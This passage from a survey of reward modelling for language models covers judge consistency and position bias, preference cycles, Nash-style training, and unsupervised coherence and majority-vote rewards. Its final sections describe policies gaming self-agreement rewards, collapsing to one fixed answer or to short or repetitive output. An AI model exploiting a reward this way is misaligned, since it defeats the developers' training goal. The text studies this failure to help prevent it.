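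The title claims more than the experiments can show, though. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so hiding the question removes little information. The models react to wrong questions and altered numbers, so they do compare the solution with the question when they can see it. The question also mattered more in a harder setting, with a weak 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. Picking the best of eight solutions raised the score from 24.8% to 35.2% with the question, but only to 32.2% without it. With the wrong question, the score fell to 24.0%, slightly lower than with no selection.

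Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, deliberately built a reward out of qualities like these, so that it needs no answer key. It is a weighted sum of three scores, which they put on a common scale by comparing the responses to the same prompt:

$$R = 0.1\,\text{confidence} + 0.2\,\text{relevance} + 0.7\,\text{coherence}$$

Confidence is calculated from the probabilities the policy gave to its own words. Relevance measures whether the reasoning follows from the question, draws on any documents supplied, and leads to the answer. Coherence means logical consistency and general quality, and an existing 70-billion-parameter reward model scores it.

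To test the reward, the researchers had each policy write several attempts at the questions in Malik and colleagues' benchmark and kept the attempt with the highest score. For Llama-3.1-8B, random picks were right 67.2% of the time, compared with 65.4% for picks by confidence, 72.3% by relevance, and 78.6% by either coherence or the weighted sum. Confidence alone did worse than random picking for all three policies tested, and adding confidence and relevance to coherence changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the large reward model that scored coherence. Because such models typically learn from preference labels, we can conclude little from this result about whether logical coherence by itself predicts correctness.

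The combined signal was more useful for training. The researchers paired good and bad attempts for DPO, choosing them either by reward or by whether the answer was right. The Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 39.6% to 48.4% after training on the pairs chosen by reward, and to 43.4% after training on those chosen by correctness. The reward could also be used to distinguish between attempts with right answers, which is impossible with an answer key alone. According to GPT-4o, the pairs chosen by reward contained far fewer right answers with flawed reasoning.

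This comparison put the answer reward at a disadvantage, because the policy was trained to choose among a few responses and could easily guess the right one. In a further test with GRPO, the Llama model scored 38.0% on MATH-500 with the reasoning reward alone, which was below its starting score. It scored 40.8% with the answer reward alone and 45.4% with both. For most models and tasks in that test, the combination did at least as well as either reward alone. This fits the Qwen team's result for judges, where each part of the reward prevented a failure that the other allowed.

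### Do human reasons import human errors?

Rationale consistency can look like a more detailed form of approval. It rewards a judge for giving the same reasons as the annotators, so a judge gets no credit for a valid reason they missed and scores well for repeating a misreading they share. In the advertisement example, the experts took "Tips" to be a product name and the limit to mean 100 characters, although the request specified neither. The longest advertisement in the first response is 120 characters with its hashtags, but a judge that took the limit to mean 100 words would have had no reason to object and would have lost the point.

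In another case from Wang, Liu and colleagues' paper, the training reward would have penalised a judge for a true observation. A user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. One response suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, a minister under Thatcher, but Douglas Hurd was one too. One annotator remarked on Hurd's real first name, but GPT-5 left this out as extraneous when it compiled the list of human points. When GPT-5 later judged the same pair of responses, its second reason was that the response had moved to Howe without mentioning Hurd, which matched nothing on the list. Its other three reasons covered all three human points, so it still scored 100%. In training, however, having an unmatched reason in second place would have lowered the rationale reward from 1 to about 0.81. A judge trained this way learns to omit, or put last, anything the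 annotators overlooked.

The evidence so far suggests that training judges to match human reasons does not mainly teach them human errors. If it did, their accuracy should have fallen on JudgeBench, where labels depend on whether responses are objectively correct rather than on which ones people like. Instead, it rose by more than six points. Specific reasons are also easier to audit than bare preferences. A reviewer can check a claim about an advertisement's length by counting its characters, but has nothing to check if the label records only that the second response is better.

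Wang, Liu and colleagues infer from the low scores of even the best models that language models cannot yet replace human annotators in this role. But two careful experts may also list different faults in the same response, so a score of 0.4 may partly reflect legitimate differences in emphasis. The natural ceiling for the score would be the human experts' agreement with one another.

An alternative is to check whether the judge's reasons are true, rather than whether a human gave the same ones. DeepSeek did this for maths with DeepSeekMath-V2, which uses a second verifier to penalise a judge for inventing faults in a proof. This is harder outside maths. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on 49 critiques they had labelled sound or unsound. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 92% when it compared their main points with a human critique.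 GPT-4o mini was right 27% and 73% of the time. The sample is small and newer models may judge critiques better, but the human critiques gave these models information they could not get by checking alone.

In training, it is therefore safest to use human reasons as a list of faults the judge must not miss, with no penalty for other true points. The formula for rationale consistency already works roughly this way when the judge may list enough reasons, but the reward used in training does not. With no penalty at all, a judge could pad its list with guesses, so any extra reasons would need to be checked separately against the text. Such checks are feasible for a missing name or a broken length limit, but much less so for a disputed step in a philosophical argument, where even expert ratings can differ.

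## How coherent should a reward model's judgements be?

Checking a judge's reasons takes human critiques or careful fact-checking, while checking whether its judgements are consistent mostly takes extra queries. These can test whether its preferences stay the same when the responses are swapped or the prompt is reworded, whether its preferences are consistent across chains of comparisons, and whether its numerical scores agree with its direct choices. Current judges often fail the swap test but rarely produce true preference cycles, so most of their incoherence is a fault to remove. Cycles in a group's preferences are different, because they can arise even when every member is perfectly coherent.

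### Swapping the responses

In the swap test, a judge compares two responses in both orders. It fails if it picks the same position both times or, where ties are allowed, declares a tie in only one order.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran this test on 13 language models. They took 650 questions with six answers each, and every judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and were closer in quality. The hard set is more like RLHF, where a judge compares several responses from one policy.

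| Judge | Pairs failing the swap test, easy set | Pairs failing the swap test, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students (50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The students are not a fair baseline because different students judged the two orders, whereas each model judged both. The students' figures therefore include disagreement between people.

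Other tests give similar or worse results. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, eight judges failed 31.4% of the time on average, and the best failed 24.4% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset. A judge that chose at random would contradict itself half the time, so a rate this high requires a strong preference for one position.

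This position bias depends partly on the layout of the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. They first brought the summaries to nearly equal length, because the longer one had been winning about 74% of decided comparisons. When the judges had to pick a winner, they changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs after the two summaries were swapped. In seven of eight settings, they favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. With the article last, those figures were 7% and 26%. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias in one layout and apply the same correction to every other.

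*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts favouring the first response. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B, and reasoning and frontier models generally had less bias. But this measure lets opposite position preferences cancel out. If a judge sees each pair in both orders and picks the first position both times on a share $p_1$ of pairs and the second position both times on a share $p_2$, its position bias is only $|p_1-p_2|/2$. With the article last, gpt-oss-120b had $p_1$ = 11.3% and $p_2$ = 12.3% in Zarei and colleagues' tests. Its position bias by this measure would be 0.005, yet it changed its verdict on almost 24% of pairs when the responses were swapped.

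Zarei and colleagues also tried to prevent contradictions. They had judges compare the summaries on one criterion at a time, then also had them write an analysis of each summary before answering and allowed them to answer "Equal". Together, the analysis and the "Equal" option cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges rated the summaries equal in both orders on 51% to 67% of pairs, and consistently picked a winner on only 9% to 29%, compared with 37% to 73% when they wrote the analysis but had no "Equal" option. This is a real drawback in training, because a judge that rates every pair equal is perfectly coherent but has zero reward variance, so the policy learns nothing from it.

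### Rewording the prompt

Scalar scorers pass the swap test automatically, but rewording the prompt can still change their rankings. Zhou and Li worded each request in three ways and counted how often a reward model ranked the same four responses identically for all three wordings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the scalar scorer with the highest pairwise accuracy, did so 58% of the time. Among generative judges that ranked all four responses at once, Qwen3-235B did so 16% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 10% and Qwen2.5-7B under 2%.

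This test is strict because four responses have 24 possible orders and swapping two adjacent responses is enough to fail. Even so, consistency differed widely between designs. Pairwise accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, since it was about 70% for both Skywork's scorer and Qwen3-235B. Making a judge more consistent can also make it less accurate. When DeepSeek-V3.2 scored each response separately instead of ranking all four, its consistency rose from 10% to 42%, but its pairwise accuracy fell from 67.8% to 52.5%.

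### Chains of comparisons

A judge is transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Without ties, the three comparisons among A, B and C have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that picked each winner at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average.

Real judges produce far fewer cycles than coin tosses would, once order effects are removed. Zarei and colleagues examined 800 triples in each setting and kept those in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of the remaining triples in any setting were cycles, and half of the settings had none. Only 117 to 365 triples per setting passed the filter, so these rates are imprecise. But coin tosses would have left about 100 triples, 25 of them cyclic, whereas the setting with 117 had no cycles. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai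 and Becker, 2026) reports a strict cycle rate of 0.0% for all six of its judges.

Higher published figures mostly come from ties. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-70B violated transitivity in 15.2% of the sets of responses tested. In most of these violations, the judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferred A to C. A sensible judge can do this if it declares a tie whenever two responses differ by less than half a point. If A, B and C deserve 5.8, 5.4 and 5.0, it will call each neighbouring pair equal and still prefer A to C. Wang, Song and colleagues reduced the rate to 4.4% by adding up the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss over both orders of the two responses and choosing the most likely outcome.

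Order effects also explain most of the apparent intransitivity in Feng and colleagues' results. They counted the fewest changes needed to make a judge's 30 verdicts on a question fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 4.08 changes per question on the hard set. It failed the swap test on a quarter of the 15 pairs, and each failure requires at least one change, so order effects account for 3.75 of the 4.08. Intransitivity adds only about 0.33, although fixing order effects may also remove some cycles.

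### Scores and direct choices

A judge can also contradict itself by giving A the higher score and then choosing B in a direct comparison. Wang, Song and colleagues found mismatches on 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, including cases where it scored two answers equally but preferred one when comparing them directly. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 Chat's scores agreed with its choices on 78% of easy pairs and 42% of hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best on the swap test, agreement fell from 69% to 33%.

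Coarse scores are a large part of the problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two responses received the same score 67% of the time, while direct comparison almost always produced a winner.

A judge's probabilities contain more information than its final score. Suppose it gives one response a 60% chance of deserving a 4 and a 40% chance of deserving a 5, and another a 70% chance of deserving a 4 and a 30% chance of deserving a 3. Both receive a 4 if the judge reports the most likely score, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.7. Wang, Song and colleagues used expected scores on a finer scale, which cut mismatches from 23.3% to 14.9%.

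However, a judge's scores are sometimes a better guide than its direct choice between two responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes cases where a judge's choices look decisive even though its average scores for the two responses are almost equal. If the choice also changes when the responses swap places, the near-equal scores are probably more accurate.

### What a scalar reward cannot express

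A scalar reward always produces a transitive ranking, because its scores are ordinary numbers. It therefore cannot represent a cycle, even when the preferences it is supposed to learn contain one.

The French mathematician Condorcet described how such cycles arise in the eighteenth century. Suppose three correct answers to the coat problem differ in style: A is brief, B works through every step and C uses a diagram. Three equally large groups of people rank them as follows:

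| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, and each individual's preferences are consistent. But no single ranking can match more than two of the three majorities. The ranking ABC, for example, puts A above C, although the majority prefers C to A.

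Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of each preference is a difference between two scores, so the log-odds around the circle must cancel:

$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)+\big(r(B)-r(C)\big)+\big(r(C)-r(A)\big)=0$$

In the data, each log-odds is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and the three sum to 2.08. If people compare every pair equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, and the best fit gives all three the same score. The reward model then predicts 0.5 for every pair, although people actually prefer one response in each pair two thirds of the time.

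The fit gets worse if people never compare C with A. The model can then match the other two majorities exactly, but only by predicting that 80% of people prefer A to C, when in fact 33% do.

When A, B and C score equally, the drift penalty also keeps the policy the same as the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, training won't change those rates, even though people would prefer C to the policy's responses about 62% of the time.

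### Learning without a single score

A general preference model takes a prompt and two responses and directly estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other. It can therefore represent all three majorities in the example. It doesn't give a response a score of its own, so the policy needs a different goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the problem as a game between two policies, in which each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. A policy $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium of this game if no other policy beats it more than half the time:

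$$\mathcal{P}(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time. Always answering with A wins against this policy with probability $\frac13\big(\frac12+\frac23+\frac13\big)=\frac12$, and the same is true of B and C.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes the version used for language models, which also keeps the policies close to the reference policy. With a penalty of strength $\tau$ on both players, the problem is

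$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Training first fits the preference model to the labels and then searches for the equilibrium. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that one version beat a policy trained with ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time on text summarisation. That version trained against a mixture of itself and the reference policy, weighted mostly towards itself. A preference model based on PaLM 2 decided the winners, so the result doesn't show that people preferred the summaries. The original paper also warns that the two methods relied on different learned models, whose quality could explain part of the difference.

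Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) breaks the game into a series of simpler training rounds. In each round, a response's reward is its win rate, which is its average chance of beating the current policy's responses. Training then shifts the policy towards responses with high win rates, and the next round measures win rates against the updated policy. In theory, a mixture of the policies from all the rounds approaches the equilibrium.

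*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested the practical version of DNO. Over three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. These gains provide little evidence about whether allowing cycles helps, because the practical version has GPT-4o give each response a numerical rating and then trains the policy on pairs with a wide gap between ratings. Preferences derived from one set of ratings are transitive, like those of a scalar scorer. GPT-4o also supplied example answers for training and judged the final results, so its judgements may have favoured policies trained on its output.

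Comparing responses also takes more computation than scoring them. A scalar scorer needs eight evaluations for eight responses, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. The theory requires the probabilities for the two responses in a pair to add up to 1, so a judge whose verdicts depend on the order of the responses doesn't define a proper game until those verdicts are averaged over both orders. Most analyses assume the game is fixed and known in advance. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that a policy learning from new comparisons has to explore deliberately to discover the game.

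Users may not want the equilibrium, either. In the example, each group gets its favourite style only a third of the time. If the developer could tell the groups apart, three ordinary scalar rewards could give every group its favourite every time.

### Are cycles noise or disagreement?

Several results suggest that inconsistency is mostly noise from close comparisons. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo violated transitivity more often when the models it compared were similar in ability. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo violated it more often than GPT-4 Turbo did. *ELSPR* (2025) treats non-transitive preferences as faults in a judge's training data and removes them.

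Brocai and Becker argue that many of these faults do little harm. They had judges compare 200 school texts that teachers had rated for difficulty. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict when the two texts swapped places on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet the rankings built from their verdicts matched the teachers' almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. The judges mostly changed their verdicts on texts of similar difficulty, where a mistake barely affects the ranking. Across all the judges, on these texts and a set of student essays, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on pairs that were far apart, but only 0.56 with consistency on all pairs.

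Feng and colleagues found a much closer link, a correlation of 0.89 between overall swap failures and errors on labelled questions. They used judges with a wider range of ability and counted errors on individual pairs, whereas Brocai and Becker measured a ranking built from many comparisons, in which random errors partly cancel out. RLHF usually compares only a handful of similar responses to each prompt, so inconsistency on close pairs affects the reward more directly than it affects such a ranking.

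The argument for keeping cycles starts from Condorcet's groups, where the cycle accurately describes what people want. Tsai and colleagues cite a proof that such cycles are highly likely under one standard kind of preference model. Brocai and Becker's experiment couldn't have detected the value of a real cycle because it scored judges against a human ranking, so a judge that reproduced a cycle would have scored worse.

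Whether a cycle is worth keeping depends mainly on whose preferences it describes. A single judge almost never produces a cycle that survives the swap test, so a cycle in its verdicts most likely comes from an order effect or a change of criteria. The judge might compare A with B on accuracy but B with C on tone. Feng and colleagues had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, which cut swap failures by 16%.

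Tests on a single judge can't detect cycles in a population's combined preferences. To find those, a developer needs many people's labels for the same pairs, preferably with a record of who gave each label. Removing every cycle from these labels would also remove the evidence that groups of people disagree.

### What language models' own preferences suggest about judges

Two studies from 2026 measured the coherence of language models' own preferences, such as which task they choose to do, rather than their assessments of other models' responses. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and had them begin the one they picked. When the tasks were answering Quora-style questions, more capable models tended to have fewer preference cycles (correlation −0.67).

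Position bias accounts for part of this trend. The order of the options was random, so a model that always picked the first one would produce as many cycles as one choosing at random, whatever the tasks were. On a set of professional tasks, for example, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 257 to 1. When the researchers left out models with strong position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For the professional tasks it was −0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

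Wang, Lobanova and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever causes them. The cause matters for a judge, though, because averaging over both orders can remove a position effect but not a genuine cycle.

A model can do well on simple comparisons and still be incoherent. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested models on 100 statements, each written in seven versions ordered from least to most desirable. When models compared two versions of the same statement, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time. The models also compared every version with 30 other statements. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so a statement's win rate against a fixed rival should never fall as the statement improves. On average, this held for only 59.5% of the statement–rival combinations,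 with individual models ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%.

This property, strict monotonicity, is demanding, because a single small drop across six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps showed no drop. A model can also pass by being insensitive, for example by always picking the rival. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its win rates hardly changed as the statements improved.

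More capable models were not reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models (the smallest rose from 25.3% to 58.2%) but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models were least coherent on religion and personal freedom, subjects on which people disagree.

Neither study shows how coherent these models are as judges. A judge's prompt specifies what to value, which may make its verdicts more consistent than choices made without such instructions. Still, the results are a reason to test even very capable judges for order effects and to look most closely at their verdicts on contested subjects.

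The improvement test would also be easy to adapt for judges. A developer could take a response with several arithmetic mistakes, correct them one at a time, and compare each version with the same competing response in both orders. The probability that the judge gives to the corrected response should never fall, and it should rise at least once, because otherwise a judge unaffected by the corrections would pass. A drop would be a serious fault in a reward model, because the policy would receive a lower reward for a better response.

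## Can coherence replace labels as a training target?

The tests in the previous section use coherence to find faults in a judge, and a more ambitious idea is to train on it directly, without labels. True judgements support one another, while mistakes often conflict, so a coherent set of judgements has a good chance of being mostly true. In experiments, training on coherence has brought out abilities that a model already had. It can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently, because the mistaken answers also agree with one another. Long training on agreement has often led models to give uniform, wrong answers.

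### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, turned this idea into a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It starts with a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, and a set of unlabelled claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". ICM searches for the true/false labels that fit together best, and the model then trains on those labels. The score for a set of labelled claims $D$ is

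$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus (x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label. The sum is called mutual predictability. It measures how confidently the pretrained model predicts each label after seeing all the other labelled claims as examples. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The logical rules are simple. A can't be better than B while B is better than A, and two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right.

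The paper gives an example with four claims in two opposing pairs. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The rules require exactly one claim in each pair to be labelled true, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. A labelling that favours honesty and cheating scores badly because no single idea explains both labels, while one that favours honesty and correct code scores well.

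Reversing every correct label produces a labelling that favours lying and cheating but also contains no contradictions. It scores lower only because the pretrained model has learned what "harmless" means. The theorem linking coherence to accuracy couldn't determine which of the two labellings is correct, so ICM has to rely on pretraining to choose between them, and coherence then extends that choice across the claims.

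No computer can try every labelling of thousands of claims, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one with a logical link to a claim that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable given the others.
3. Repair contradictions by trying every permitted combination of labels for the conflicting claims and keeping the one with the highest score.
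4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $T$ falls from 10 towards 0.01 during the search.

Accepting some worse labels early helps the search escape a bad start, and the search can also relabel a claim later. The repair step is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is weak. With $\alpha$ at its usual starting value of 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score no more than a 0.04 drop in log-probability does.

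The logical rules matter more for some tasks than for others. Without them, ICM nearly always gave the same label to every claim about which response was better, but it rarely labeled every claim the same on a test of common misconceptions. Labels that are all the same are easy to predict from one another, but they are useless for training.

Llama models trained on ICM's labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones, with 77.0% accuracy compared with 78.1% at judging maths solutions, and 90.9% compared with 92.0% on common misconceptions. On helpfulness and harmlessness, measured against the majority view of four people, ICM reached 68.0% and training on crowdworkers' labels reached 65.5%. At identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man, ICM reached about 80% and human annotators 60%, so training on those annotators' labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

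Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained on correct labels with random errors added to match the accuracy of ICM's labels exactly, and got worse results than with ICM's. They suspect that ICM's labels are easier to learn from because they match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes match that understanding too, and a consistency check is unlikely to find them.

### A reward model trained without labels

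The same researchers then used ICM to train a reward model from a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The responses were too long for the model to process thousands of them at once, so the researchers used a faster version of ICM. It trains the model on most of the data, relabels the rest, and resolves contradictions in favour of the label with the highest confidence.

With 5,000 pairs labelled this way, the reward model averaged 79% on the original RewardBench. It beat a reward model trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but did worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels. The gap was clearest on two difficult parts of the benchmark, where most of the reward models scored close to chance and the one trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%.

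They used the two reward models trained on 5,000 pairs to train two assistants, each for 250,000 episodes. A stronger reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, gave the assistants about the same average score. The assistant whose reward model was trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. It also learned faster, up to 2.5 times as fast on chat. This may only be because its reward model spread the scores more widely, which Razin and colleagues' theory predicts would speed up learning. Since another reward model did the grading, the results measure agreement with Anthropic's usual standard rather than with users or checked answers.

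To show where ICM fails, Wen, Ankner and colleagues created pairs of poems and, in each pair, labelled the poem that mentioned the sun as better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't judge poems by whether they mention the sun. A developer could state this preference in one sentence, but the model could never find it by making its judgements more consistent. The researchers say that people are still needed to write the principles an assistant should follow and to check that the model interprets them correctly. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical analysis by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), similarly finds that such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the truth well.

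### Majority vote as a reward

Training can also reward a policy for agreeing with itself. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the policy trains on the test questions without the correct answers. The policy generates 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

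The early gains were large. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 26.8% to 35.0%. On MATH-500, majority-vote training did nearly as well as training on the true answers to the same questions.

Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, which would be odd if mathematical ability were the main limit on its score. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut its average response to them from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model may have learned mainly to finish its answers and present them properly. Random rewards also raised scores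 for Qwen models, as described earlier, so the size of the gain doesn't show how much the policy learned from the votes.

### When 60 of 100 samples are wrong

Suppose the policy answers the coat problem 100 times, and 60 responses say £50 while 40 say £48. The majority answer is £50, so the 60 wrong responses each get a reward of 1 and the 40 right ones get 0. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more probable, which increases the majority for £50 in the next vote.

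He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Let $p$ be the share of responses with the majority answer. If one round of training reaches the best policy under a drift penalty of strength $\lambda$, the new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\lambda}}{p\,e^{1/\lambda}+1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, and with each new policy serving as the reference policy for the next round, the shares develop as follows:

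| Round | Share with the majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 97% | 3% |

The average reward rises the same way in both cases, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell them apart. Each step of real training moves only part of the way, but He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result. A fixed reference policy would stop the rise at 80% in this example, but with a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, even the first round would take the share above 99.99%.

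Training therefore helps on a question only if the right answer is the policy's most common answer. On an open-ended question, 30 right answers out of 100 are enough if the other 70 are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. A judge comparing two responses has only two options, so it must be right more than half the time on that pair.

Majority-vote training can make a judge less accurate even if its average accuracy starts above 50%. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. Majority-vote training would push it towards 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, so its average would fall towards 50%.

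He, Zuo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small Qwen model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward based on confidence instead of a vote. The model's preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three problems. On the other 22, training strengthened the answer the model started with.

Zuo and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for the gains on hard problems. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at first, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. The model's mistakes varied so much that most of them differed from the majority answer and correctly got 0. But the 92% figure makes the rewards look more useful than they are. Suppose 17 of 100 responses share one wrong answer, 10 are right and the other 73 are all different. Then 73% of the rewards are right, yet every response that earns a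 1 is wrong. Scattered mistakes help instead by keeping the leading wrong answer's lead small, so the right answer can still overtake it.

### How longer training collapses

The policy could earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that training can produce such a policy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on about 17,000 maths problems. At first the model improved about as fast as it did when rewarded for matching the true answers. After roughly 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy on other tests began to fall while the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

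A model's reasoning can remain sensible after its final answer stops depending on it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model at step 846 of such training. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also worked out the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because the final answer in every other sample was also 0.

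He, Zuo and colleagues tested five rewards based on a policy's agreement or confidence and tuned the settings for each. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

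Overall scores can hide damage long before a collapse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual problems through majority-vote training. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models kept their ability to solve 44.5% of the problems, learned to solve only 0.7%, and got worse on 21.6% that they could solve at the start. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse on more than half of the MATH-500 problems while its overall score rose. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of problems.

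These results also qualify the condition on initial accuracy. Among the problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the right answer had won about 58% of the early votes. An early lead for the right answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will end up choosing it. All problems share the same weights, so training on one can change the answer to another.

Several measures delay or prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues stopped training at the right time by checking accuracy on a labeled 1% of the problems. They also kept training stable by taking all the majority votes from the original model, or by using only the easiest third of the problems. He, Zuo and colleagues avoided collapse by training on at most 128 problems.

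Without using labels, Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer to a problem changes, and they reduce or skip updates when the pattern suggests that a wrong answer is becoming dominant. With this method, the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. However, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds an outside tool that can overrule a popular wrong answer.

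### The Martingale test

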